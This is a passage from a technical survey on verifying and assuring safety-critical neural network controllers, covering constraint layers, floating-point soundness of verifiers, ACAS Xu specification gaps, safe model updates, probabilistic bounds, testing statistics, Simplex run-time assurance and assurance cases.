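| DisjunctiveNet | linear rules with "and" and "or" | exact | cost grows exponentially with active rules |

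"Exact" here ignores rounding errors in the deployed program.

### Does the layer make the network less capable?

A layer that always returned (0, 0) would satisfy the motor rule but be useless. HardNet avoids this problem. Min and Azizan prove that if ordinary networks can approximate every continuous function, then networks with the HardNet layer can approximate every continuous function that satisfies the rules. Zhao and colleagues prove the same for CAffNet.

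For a layer that moves outputs to the nearest point of a convex set, the reason is short. Let $t$ be a desired output that satisfies the rules, and let $\Pi$ be the projection. Then

$$\lVert \Pi(\hat y)-t\rVert=\lVert \Pi(\hat y)-\Pi(t)\rVert\le\lVert\hat y-t\rVert$$

The projection leaves the target $t$ unchanged, and projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart, so the corrected output is at least as close to the target as the raw one. If the target for the motors is (0.75, 0.25), the correction reduces the error from about 0.29 to 0.07.

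This argument fails for rules with alternatives. Under the rule "$y\le-1$ or $y\ge1$", a raw output of 0.01 becomes 1 and a raw output of −0.01 becomes −1, so a tiny change in the input can reverse the decision.

The theorems also do not establish whether training finds a good network. That can depend on whether the layer is present during training or only added afterwards. Leino and colleagues saw no clear advantage in training with their layer, but more recent results on numerical outputs favour it. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to steer a simulated robot past three obstacles. When they added the projection only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. When they trained with the projection, the robot arrived close to the goal without a collision. Grontas and colleagues likewise warn that adding their layer afterwards may reduce performance.

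The robot behaved safely, but its average penalty for distance from the goal and steering effort was about twice that of robots whose networks had no working guarantee. Those networks broke 2.6 percent of the constraints, and part of the difference in penalty probably arises because their robots could cut through obstacles.

### Restricting the weights instead

A developer can also enforce the rule on the weights before deployment, so that the network needs no correction in use. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) divides the network into a large inner part and a linear output step, and inserts a clip between the two that forces each intermediate number into an interval. The intervals are constants or simple functions of the input, so a solver can check the output step for every value the clip allows without analysing the inner part.

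If a network clips two intermediate numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, to between 0 and 1 and outputs $0.8z_1+0.5z_2$, the output would be 1.3 when $z_1=z_2=1$. This would break a rule that the output must be at most 1. Changing the weights to 0.65 and 0.35, the nearest safe values, guarantees that the rule holds for every input, however the network computes $z_1$ and $z_2$. The change may be unnecessary, because the network may never produce values of $z_1$ and $z_2$ that push the output above 1 with the original weights.

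Francobaldi and Lombardi adjust the output weights in this way after every training step and once more at the end. The guarantee holds only if the final adjustment succeeds, which it is not certain to do, though it did for every model they report. The networks were slightly less accurate than those whose outputs were corrected in use, but much faster. In a task that forbade certain pairs of labels, correcting each output took up to 8,192 times as long as an ordinary prediction, while SMLE took about twice as long. When only the training labels were corrected, networks still broke the rule, in the worst cases on more than half of the test inputs.

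*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) uses a logic solver to choose the weights of the last layer. Interval bounds give the range of outputs the earlier layers can produce, and extra connections carry the inputs named in the safety rule's precondition directly to the last layer. The solver looks for weights that satisfy the rule for everything within the bounds and fit as many training examples as possible. Gradient descent trains the earlier layers. Each update changes the bounds and can invalidate the guarantee, so the algorithm saves the network first.

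All the networks trained with DeepSaDe satisfied their rules. One task was to predict a household's expenses, with the total required to stay below the household's income. A network trained with a penalty obeyed its rules on 93.5 percent of test cases, but for about 97 percent of the data points, Marabou found a counterexample nearby. DeepSaDe left no counterexamples, but its training took 28 hours on average, compared with less than four minutes for the penalty method, and its prediction error was somewhat higher.

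Across five tasks, DeepSaDe took 10 to 500 times as long to train as the alternatives. It lost the most accuracy in reading four handwritten digits whose sum exceeded 10, where it got all four right in 6.6 percent of cases, compared with 23.9 percent for an ordinary network. In ranking types of sushi, however, it got the whole ranking right in 11.1 percent of cases, compared with 4.1 percent for a network trained with a penalty strong enough to prevent violations.

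### What an enforced rule leaves open

No layer can satisfy rules that contradict each other. In an example from Leino and colleagues, one rule applies to inputs up to 0.5 and another, with the opposite requirement, applies to inputs from 0.5 upwards. At exactly 0.5 no output satisfies both, so their layer gives no answer. HardNet and CAffNet assume that such inputs do not exist. The developer has to check this assumption or provide a fallback controller.

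The layer must also detect when a rule applies. This is easy for ACAS Xu, where the precondition is a set of limits on distances, angles and speeds. But whether a rule such as "brake if a pedestrian is ahead" applies depends on what a camera image shows. Goyal and colleagues exclude such rules because finding the object in the pixels is itself a prediction task. A constraint layer can force the car to brake whenever another network detects a pedestrian, but it cannot correct the error if that network misses one.

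An intervention that satisfies the safety property may still not help. A layer that enforces property 3 makes the aircraft turn, but not necessarily in the right direction. Similarly, the stuck robot breaks no rule by standing still near an obstacle.

Rules about consequences over time need a model of how the system moves. Zhao and colleagues used a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from danger, to turn "never hit an obstacle" into a rule for each command. In its simplest form, the rule limits the speed of approach in proportion to the remaining distance, for example to 0.5 metres per second at 0.5 metres and 0.1 metres per second at 0.1 metres. If the robot keeps to this limit, it never reaches the obstacle. However, the calculation relies on equations that predict how each command changes the robot's position. If the wheels slip, those predictions are wrong,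 and the robot can still collide even when the layer enforces its rule perfectly.

In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) use a model of the system to restrict the network's weights. They divide the possible states into cells and the possible controllers into groups, then compute where each group could take the system from each cell. They discard every group that could lead to an obstacle or to a cell with no safe group left. During training, they project the network's weights back onto the groups that remain. This guarantees that the modelled system avoids the obstacles if it starts in a cell that still has a safe group. Reaching the goal depends on the quality of the training and the data, so they verify it separately.

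## What can still go wrong after a proof?

A network with a proved safety property can still cause an accident. The computer may calculate something slightly different from the function that the verifier analysed, or the formula that defines the property may leave out a danger. Sensors, delays and other vehicles can also cause an accident even when the network satisfies the formula. A later update can change the network's weights, and the original proof covers only the old ones.

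### Rounding and the order of additions

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after every operation. In double precision, the next number after $2^{53}$ is $2^{53}+2$, so

$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0, \qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1$$

In double-precision arithmetic, a computer rounds $2^{53}+1$ to $2^{53}$, so $(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}$ gives 0, while $(2^{53}-2^{53})+1$ gives 1. A neuron adds up many products, so its value can also depend on the order of the additions. That order varies with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. On parallel hardware, it can even vary between runs of the same program.

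*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier never proves a property that is false for the network's exact mathematical function, while a practically sound verifier never proves a property that the running program can violate. The paper proves that a theoretically sound verifier is not necessarily practically sound, even if it always rounds its interval bounds outwards, because intervals computed with one order of additions can exclude a result that another order produces.

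Eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, DeepPoly and MIPVerify, were tested on digit classifiers deliberately built to behave differently in different computing environments. One classifier labeled 98.1 percent of the test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.1 percent at another. Each verifier was tested on four networks, and for at least two of them it issued proofs that would not hold under some precision or order of additions.

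Such sabotage matters most to a developer who gets a network from an untrusted source. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for the same problem in three ordinary image classifiers, using a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact arithmetic. He found false certificates only for neighbourhoods with a radius between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people use for these networks, 0.14 to 0.3, he refuted no certificate for any test image. After he deliberately changed the weights in ways that lowered accuracy by less than two points, he refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits and 7.9 percent of those for CIFAR-10. Rounding therefore looks like a small risk for normally trained classifiers of this kind and a larger one if an attacker can choose the weights.

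Accidental rounding errors matter more when a property leaves no margin. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function $x/(|x|+1)$. In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In single precision, the output is 0.9375 for an input of 15 but 0.93749994 for an input of 15.0000029, because the computer rounds the denominator up. A network with SoftSign neurons could therefore satisfy a rule such as "a longer queue never gives a shorter delay" in exact arithmetic but violate it when run as a program.

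### Proofs about the running program

One remedy is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues translated networks into C code and checked it with eight general-purpose software verifiers, which model each rounding step. Their benchmark has 912 cases with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per case.

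Software verifiers can handle parts of a neural network but are not yet a practical way to check whole networks. On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11 percent of cases, a wrong one in 3 percent and no verdict in the rest. CBMC got the most right, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC got 162 right and none wrong. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten unsafe programs safe. The average tool solved 42 percent of the single-layer cases but only 3 percent of those with small controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 cases but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

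Murray's solution keeps the analysis in exact arithmetic and adds a bound on the rounding error. The method computes a constant $L$ that limits how fast the gap between the winning score and another score can change as the input moves. If the gap at an input is $m$, the prediction cannot change within a distance $\varepsilon$ as long as $m>L\varepsilon$. With rounding, the condition becomes

$$m-L\varepsilon-(E_{\text{centre}}+E_{\text{ball}})>0$$

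where $E_{\text{centre}}$ limits the rounding error at the input itself and $E_{\text{ball}}$ limits it at every other point within $\varepsilon$. For example, a gap of 0.5 with $L=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ leaves 0.3 to spare, so the certificate survives if the two rounding errors together are at most 0.01. No choice of $L$ could absorb these errors, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

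The table shows the percentage of test inputs with a certificate, whether or not the predicted label is correct. The last two columns are for a version that also runs the network in double precision to measure part of the error.

| Task | Exact arithmetic | Worst-case rounding bound | Partly measured rounding | Milliseconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 5 |
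| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 | 14 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 | 14 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 8 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 16 |

Accounting for rounding errors causes little loss except on CIFAR-10. Network size doesn't explain the exception, since the network with 62 classes has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only 1.2 points. Murray attributes the loss to the CIFAR-10 inputs, which are much larger relative to the radius and so increase the bound on rounding errors. The times were measured on a laptop and exclude a one-off calculation that takes between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes per network. The method correctly issued no certificates for the sabotaged networks at the usual radii.

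The method has been tested only on fully connected ReLU networks, and it certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray proved the theory in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof. The theory also assumes standard rounding, which some specialised chips and optimised libraries do not follow.

A developer can also make the program always add numbers in the same order. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are practically sound if they follow the same order, precision and rounding as the running program. *TAO* (2025) notes that making computations reproducible in this way slows them down and takes engineering effort. This is probably acceptable for a controller with 300 neurons, but it may not be for a large network on many graphics processors.

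### Dangers the formula leaves out

Even if the program does exactly what the proof assumes, the ten ACAS Xu properties leave most encounters uncovered. For example, a network could satisfy all ten and still output "clear of conflict" for every intruder straight ahead at the same altitude until the intruder is 1,800 feet away, and then output a strong turn. This is possible because none of the properties applies to such an intruder at 10,000 feet.

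At the lowest speeds in property 3, the two aircraft are then about five seconds from meeting. A strong turn begun at 10,000 feet would keep them about 680 feet apart, enough to avoid a near mid-air collision, but the hypothetical network does not advise a turn until turning is almost useless.

Engineers could add properties until they cover every encounter, for example by requiring the network to agree with the lookup table everywhere. Safety would then depend on whether the table is right. Engineers can't determine that by analyzing the network, because it depends on facts about aircraft and air traffic.

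When a network's input is a camera image, it may be impossible to write even one exact rule. An example is "if there is a pedestrian in the image, the network reports one". The network receives only the brightness of each pixel, so the precondition would have to pick out every combination of values that shows a pedestrian. Clothing, posture, distance and lighting change those values, and the same dark patch may be a leg in one picture and a post in another. People also disagree about borderline cases, such as a figure half hidden by fog. Anyone who could write the exact formula could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

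Developers can prove robustness around labelled photographs, but the proof does not cover photographs that are not close to one of these. They can also let a second network define what counts as a pedestrian, but then the proof only shows that the first network agrees with the second, even where the second is wrong.

Rueß and Burton propose deriving the formula by working backwards from the safety of the whole car, but this does not fully solve the problem. The formula describes safe states of the road, while the network receives images, so a verifier would also need a model of how a camera turns each road scene into pixels.

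A proof starts from a written rule, so it cannot show that the rule differs from what people wanted. Rueß and Burton call this difference a semantic gap, "a discrepancy between the intended and specified functionality". They attribute it to unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer to machines of decisions that would otherwise need human intuition or ethical judgement. For example, a rule to brake whenever a pedestrian is ahead does not settle whether the car should brake for a life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus.

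### A safe component in an unsafe system

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that a proof can rule out collisions only if it includes the motion of the aircraft. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions from every starting position. Bak and Tran later found collisions, so no such proof is possible for the full range of speeds.

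Bak and Tran's method starts from all possible collisions and works backwards. For each group of collision states, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this step until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. They round positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the networks to keep the calculation finite.

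Bak and Tran did prove the rounded version safe under tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft that carries the system. But their analysis measures the distance between the aircraft only once per second. The collision zone is 1,000 feet wide, and fast aircraft can close by more than that in a second, so they could pass through the zone between two measurements. Bak and Tran say that existing techniques could extend the analysis to the time in between.

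Sensors also make errors. Suppose an intruder is 1,790 feet away but the radar measures 1,830 feet. Property 3 does not apply at the measured distance, so the network may give "clear of conflict" without violating it. If the radar is never off by more than 50 feet, the developer can close this gap by proving the property for all distances from 1,450 to 1,850 feet. But some sensor errors have no known limit. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare that distorts a camera image and manhole covers that cause false radar reflections.

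Delays have a similar effect. ACAS Xu sends its advisories to a remote pilot. At 1,940 feet per second, a five-second delay in the pilot's response uses up 9,700 feet, so in the example above, a correct advisory at 10,000 feet would come too late.

Other aircraft may also react. If two aircraft meet head-on and one turns left while the other turns right, both move to the same side. Each network has obeyed a rule to turn, but the two turns together may cancel the separation that either alone would have created. Rueß and Burton expect similar problems on roads where cars from different manufacturers follow different norms, because no single manufacturer controls how the cars interact.

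Finally, a formula constrains the network only when the formula's precondition is true. Rueß and Burton write that many automated systems work in an open context, an environment that nobody can specify completely and that may change after deployment. They cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a rare combination of four factors, including a truck's height, its angle, and its white color against a bright sky. If engineers don't foresee such a combination, the precondition may not cover it.

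Proofs about a network can serve as contracts when verifying the whole system. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) divides the inputs into regions and proves which outputs cannot occur in each. For ACAS Xu, this analysis found some regions completely safe and others safe only with respect to certain advisories. It also found inputs for which the network gave wrong advisories, which domain experts confirmed. A standard tool for checking system designs can then use the regions in place of the network. The conclusion covers the whole system, but it is only as reliable as the model of the sensors, the delays and the other aircraft.

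### Updates after the proof

Every proof applies to one set of weights. For example, the model $f(x)=wx+b$ with $w=0.6$ and $b=0.2$ satisfies the rule that the output is at most 1 for all $x$ between 0 and 1, because its highest output is 0.8. If retraining on new data raises $w$ to 0.9, the highest output becomes 1.1 and the rule fails. Retraining a neural network can also break a proven rule, even if it improves average accuracy.

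*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes in advance a region of weights in which a property is preserved. In the small example, one such region has $w$ between 0.4 and 0.7 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The highest output in this region is $0.7+0.3=1$. If an update proposes $w=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, the developer moves $w$ back to 0.7, and the rule holds without a new proof. This works for any new data and any training algorithm. However, the region excludes some safe choices, such as $w=0.85$ and $b=0.1$, so the guarantee restricts learning more than necessary.

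For a neural network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation with an interval for each weight instead of each input. They look for the largest box of weights $T$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_{\text{IBP}}(T,x_i,y_i)\le\delta$$

Here $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ is an upper bound on the error at example $i$ for all weights in the box, and $\delta$ is the average error the developer will accept. Gradient descent enlarges the box, while a penalty counteracts this growth when the bound exceeds $\delta$. A final check confirms the bound for the finished box. If the network has learned several tasks, the weights must stay in the region for each task.

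The guarantee concerns average performance on a task. Because the developer estimates the average from a sample, a margin is necessary. With 10,000 examples that played no part in choosing the box, a confidence of 99 percent requires a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(100)}{2\times 10{,}000}}\approx 0.015$$

To guarantee 90 percent accuracy on new data of the same kind, the box must therefore guarantee about 91.5 percent on the sample.

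Such a guarantee can limit learning. In one of the experiments, a small network that had learned to recognise two digits had to learn two more without forgetting the first pair. When its weights had to stay in a box chosen without regard to the new task, it reached only 20 percent accuracy on the new digits. When the researchers used some examples of the new digits to decide which weights needed room to change, accuracy rose to 73 percent, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. Without such examples, the best variant reached 39 percent.

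For CIFAR-10, they updated only the last layer of a larger network. They also trained classifiers for hate speech and for the sentiment of reviews, each a single layer on top of a fixed language model. These classifiers kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the original task, but this sometimes lowered their accuracy on the new one. The method is harder to apply to all the layers of a deep network because interval bounds widen from layer to layer, so the box leaves the early layers almost no room to change.

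Preserving average accuracy does not guarantee that a safety property still holds. To guarantee the property, the developer would need bounds that hold for a box of weights and a box of inputs at the same time, as in the small example. Such bounds are possible in principle but would be looser, and the experiments measured only accuracy.

The approach is most attractive when repeating the full evaluation is slow or the original data are no longer available. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also point to US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that allow planned updates to medical software if the developer can show beforehand that the updates are safe. Verifiers now take minutes at most on a small controller such as ACAS Xu, so rerunning the proof after each update is simpler, and the developer can use any weights that pass.

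## How can the remaining uncertainty be measured and managed?

Developers can express part of the remaining uncertainty as a probability of failure, estimated from partial proofs, tests and recorded errors. They can also keep a simpler, verified controller ready to take over when the learned one gets close to an unsafe state. An assurance case combines this evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. These probabilities depend on assumptions about the situations the system will meet, and those assumptions are hard to check for very rare failures.

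### How likely is a violation?

Counterexamples show that most ACAS Xu networks can violate property 2, but a counterexample doesn't show how often a network would violate a property in use. Probabilistic verification computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of a violation under an assumed distribution of inputs.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution, a common model of sensor noise. They split the inputs into boxes and run CROWN on each one. CROWN proves that the property holds throughout some boxes and fails throughout others, and the rest stay undecided. The distribution gives the probability of each box $B$, so

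$$\sum_{B\text{ proved unsafe}} \Pr(B) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{violation}) \;\le\; 1-\sum_{B\text{ proved safe}} \Pr(B)$$

For example, a network may have a single input that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If CROWN proves that the property holds for inputs below 1.5 and fails for inputs above 2, the probability of a violation is between 2.3 and 6.7 percent. Splitting the range from 1.5 to 2 into smaller intervals brings these two limits closer together.

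To choose the cuts, Li and colleagues take the most probable undecided box and run the network on sample points in it. They keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the threshold between safe and unsafe. They then fit a regression tree to these samples, and the tree's splits cut the box roughly along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Areas far from the boundary can stay in large boxes. The table compares this method with ProbStar, an older tool for ReLU networks, on nine ACAS Xu networks.

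| Network | Violation probability, tree-guided boxes | Time | Violation probability, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.0 to 1.5% | 47 s | 0.3 to 6.6% | 316 s |
| 2-2 | 0.8 to 7.6% | 241 s | 2.0 to 10.7% | 430 s |
| 2-9 | 0.0 to 4.6% | 249 s | 0.0 to 12.0% | 747 s |
| 3-1 | 2.8 to 7.7% | 190 s | 3.1 to 8.6% | 274 s |
| 3-6 | 1.8 to 8.5% | 360 s | 2.1 to 12.0% | 577 s |
| 3-7 | 0.0 to 7.6% | 386 s | 0.2 to 8.8% | 465 s |
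| 4-1 | 0.0 to 3.8% | 155 s | 0.1 to 8.5% | 347 s |
| 4-7 | 2.1 to 8.7% | 382 s | 2.1 to 12.1% | 436 s |
| 5-3 | 0.0 to 2.7% | 81 s | 0.0 to 4.6% | 145 s |

The new ranges are narrower for every network, but ProbStar often has the tighter lower limit. Both ranges contain the true value, so a developer can combine them. For network 2-2, the combined range shows that the probability is between 2.0 and 7.6 percent. The running times are harder to compare because the new method ran on a graphics processor and ProbStar ran on ordinary processors. A basic method that always halves a box along its longest side did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks.

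In the paper's description, the rule is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, but the original property 2 says it must not have the highest. The paper's version is probably a slip, because "clear of conflict" is normally the right advisory for the distant, slow intruders that property 2 covers.

The ranges are still several percentage points wide because the method leaves a box undecided once its probability is below 0.00001, and the probabilities of thousands of such boxes add up. More inputs make the ranges wider. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, they were between 8 and 65 points wide.

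The limits are also only as accurate as the assumed distribution. If the standard deviation in the small example were 2 instead of 1, the probability of a violation would be between 16 and 23 percent. The proofs for the boxes would stay valid, so a developer who learns more about the real inputs only has to recalculate the probabilities.

### What a run of tests establishes

Tests can limit the failure rate even when no verifier can handle the system. If a system fails each test with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. A developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any $p$ that would make such a run less than 5 percent likely. The largest remaining value satisfies

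$$(1-p)^n=0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand tests without a failure therefore show that the failure rate is at most about 0.3 percent, and showing that it is at most one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. For $n$ tests, the limit rises to $4.7/n$ if one fails and to $6.3/n$ if two do.

The early ACAS Xu tests simulated 1.5 million encounters, which could at best have shown that the collision rate was below two in a million. That limit is about 40 times the rate Bak and Tran later found in their own simulations.

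Three billion tests can be easy or impossible to run, depending on how long each one takes. An ACAS Xu network needs about 26,000 arithmetic operations per input, so a graphics processor can compute three billion advisories in minutes and check each against a formula. But if each test is an hour of driving, 1,000 cars would have to drive day and night for more than 340 years.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Ten hours of video at 30 frames per second contain about a million frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer than a million tests. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every failure and that the system stays the same, so the count starts again after each change to the weights.

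Most importantly, the tests must resemble actual use. Suppose all failures happen in fog, which makes up 1 percent of the tests but 10 percent of driving. The failure rate on the road is then ten times the rate in the tests. If the tests contain no fog, they give no upper bound on the failure rate in fog.

A partial proof can reduce the number of tests needed. If a verifier proves the property for boxes that contain 99.9 percent of the inputs in use, failures can occur only in the remaining 0.1 percent. A developer can then draw all the tests from that remainder, where $n$ tests without a failure give an upper bound of $0.001\times 3/n$ on the overall failure rate. Showing that the rate is at most one in a billion then takes three million tests instead of three billion. But this works only if the developer knows that the remainder accounts for no more than 0.1 percent of use.

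### Error margins from past cases

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around a network's estimates, using past cases with known answers. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an intruder and the developer has $n$ recorded estimates with the true distances. To allow a miss rate of $\alpha$, the developer sorts the $n$ errors by size and uses the one at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

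as the margin. With 999 cases and a miss rate of 1 percent, $k$ is 990. If the 990th error is 42 feet, the system treats every new estimate as correct to within 42 feet. Sorted together with the 999 recorded errors, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so the chance that it is within the margin is at least 99 percent.

This argument holds however well the network learned, and a poor network gets a wide margin. However, the new case must come from the same source as the recorded ones, so the guarantee can fail if sensors age or traffic changes.

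The 99 percent is also an average over all cases. If one intruder in ten is a small drone, the margin could hold for every large aircraft but for only 90 percent of drones, and the average would still be 99 percent. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how newer conformal bounds that depend on the state of the system can form part of a written contract between a perception network and the software that uses its output.

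When a sensor's error has no known limit, a proof can use a conformal margin instead. For example, if the proof of property 3 covers an extra 42 feet at each end of its distance range, a distance error has at most a 1 percent chance of causing a violation per measurement.

That is far from one in a billion, and conformal prediction needs about as much data as testing to reach that rate. With fewer than about a billion recorded cases, $k$ would be larger than $n$, and no finite margin would provide the guarantee. Repeated measurements also raise the chance of a miss, which could be as high as 50 percent in an encounter with 50 measurements. Developers can avoid this by ranking the largest errors from each past encounter instead. The resulting margin covers every measurement in a new encounter with a probability of at least 99 percent.

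### A verified controller in reserve

Run-time assurance limits what a learned controller can do while the system operates. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. Engineers have since used it in flight control and spacecraft. The learned controller runs the system in normal operation, with a simpler, verified controller as a backup. A verified decision module checks each action the learned controller proposes and switches to the backup before the system leaves the region from which the backup can recover.

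Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and its verified controller can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{2^2}{2\times 1}=2\text{ metres}$$

to stop. If the decision module checks ten times per second, the robot covers 0.2 metres between checks. At 2.5 metres from the wall, the learned controller may keep this speed for another step, because 2.3 metres will remain. At 2.1 metres it may not, because the remaining 1.9 metres would be too short to stop. The module has to switch at that point, although the robot is not yet in danger.

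The robot stays safe however badly the network has learned, provided that the robot starts inside the recoverable region, its sensors measure its state accurately enough, the model of its motion is correct, and the decision module finishes its calculation in time. Poor learning still reduces performance, because the verified controller takes over more often.

Caution also reduces performance. If the floor might be wet and the developer assumes braking at only 0.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance doubles to 4 metres and the verified controller takes over much earlier, even on a dry floor. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this loss for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Before use, they compute a separate recoverable region for each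 range of path curvature. As the robot drives, the decision module considers only the curvatures that the robot may meet during a recovery, so the region is at least as large as one that must work for every curvature.

Several verified controllers with different speeds and steering settings also back up the learned controller. It may continue as long as at least one of them could recover from the next predicted state. After a takeover, the learned controller regains control only once the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path, which prevents rapid switching between controllers.

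The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands. In tests that included simulations and a physical robot, the system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. Predicting one step ahead is enough for the guarantee if the robot moves exactly as the equations describe. For more realistic motion, Jäger and colleagues used a detailed simulator to find how far ahead the module must predict, so safety on the real robot rests partly on tests.

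Other forms of run-time assurance have their own drawbacks. A safety filter changes each unsafe command as little as possible, much like a constraint layer, but commands can flip rapidly near the edge of the safe region and wear out the motors. A system can also blend the two controllers' commands, but if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the blended command may steer straight into it.

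Switching controllers doesn't help if both depend on a camera network that has missed a pedestrian. A second copy of the same network would miss the pedestrian too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the idea to perception, building on the principle that different algorithms or sensors are less likely to fail together. Rueß and Burton describe monitors that switch to a safer perception channel when an input is unlike the training data. They note that this way of measuring uncertainty is flawed because it treats an input from the training set as completely certain even if the network gets it wrong.

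Rueß and Burton think that a safe backup channel makes traditional safety engineering possible for only a rather small class of systems. The backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state by itself. This is simpler for a delivery robot, which can just stop, than for an aircraft.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. It connects proofs and tests to a claim about the whole system and states the assumptions behind each step. For a collision-avoidance network, the case might contain the following claims.

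| Claim | Evidence | A doubt to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the dangerous encounters | hazard analysis, study of whole encounters | an encounter that nobody foresaw |
| The network obeys the rules | a verifier's proof | a fault in the verifier |
| The onboard program matches the verified network | limits on rounding errors | different arithmetic on new hardware |
| Sensor errors stay within their margins | recorded flights | weather missing from the recordings |
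| The backup takes over in time | proof of the decision module, timing tests | a sensor fault that also misleads the module |

Rueß and Burton want engineers to identify every relevant source of uncertainty, measure it, calculate how it spreads through the system, and add safeguards until the total is low enough to give a tolerable level of confidence in safe behaviour. One target they mention is less than one hazardous behaviour in $10^9$ units of operating time.

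They illustrate the calculation with a perception network that is the only possible cause of failure. In that case,

$$\Pr(\text{system fails})=\Pr(\text{system fails}\mid\text{network is faulty})\times\Pr(\text{network is faulty})$$

If the network has a 5 percent chance of being faulty, and a faulty network leads to an accident with probability 0.001, the probability of an accident caused by a faulty network is 0.00005. The formula is sound, but the 5 percent is hard to justify. Rueß and Burton suggest estimating it from the assurance case or from the training process, for instance by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, though, so their agreement may be misleading.

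The main objection to this programme, which Rueß and Burton themselves report, is that methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case can give implausible results. If three simulation studies each leave a 10 percent doubt about a claim, multiplying the doubts gives 0.1 percent. But if all three used the same simulator, and there is a 5 percent chance that it misrepresents the danger, the doubt cannot fall much below 5 percent. The calculation can also be too pessimistic. A case that needs 100 independent claims, each 99 percent certain, would be only 37 percent certain overall. Rueß and Burton see no plausible justification for relying on these methods in safety engineering without strong evidence that the resulting figures are trustworthy.

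Engineers can list specific reasons why the argument might be wrong and try to eliminate each one, instead of calculating a number. Rueß and Burton call such reasons defeaters and want engineers to search for them systematically, including by building a case for the opposite conclusion. This makes the argument easier to criticise, which seems more useful than a precise number with a weak basis. However, the list can include only doubts that somebody has thought of, so it does not show how much risk remains.

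### What regulators ask for

Established safety standards do not fit learned components well. Rueß and Burton explain that under DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for cars, engineers are expected to specify the correct behaviour completely before the system operates. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, instead addresses what an assurance case must contain. *Characterisation of AI*, from Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR), also lists ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

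Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Under this guidance, developers should define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that it remains stable throughout them. They should also test it in adverse conditions and with inputs from outside its intended range, and check that it keeps its required properties when moved to the onboard computer.

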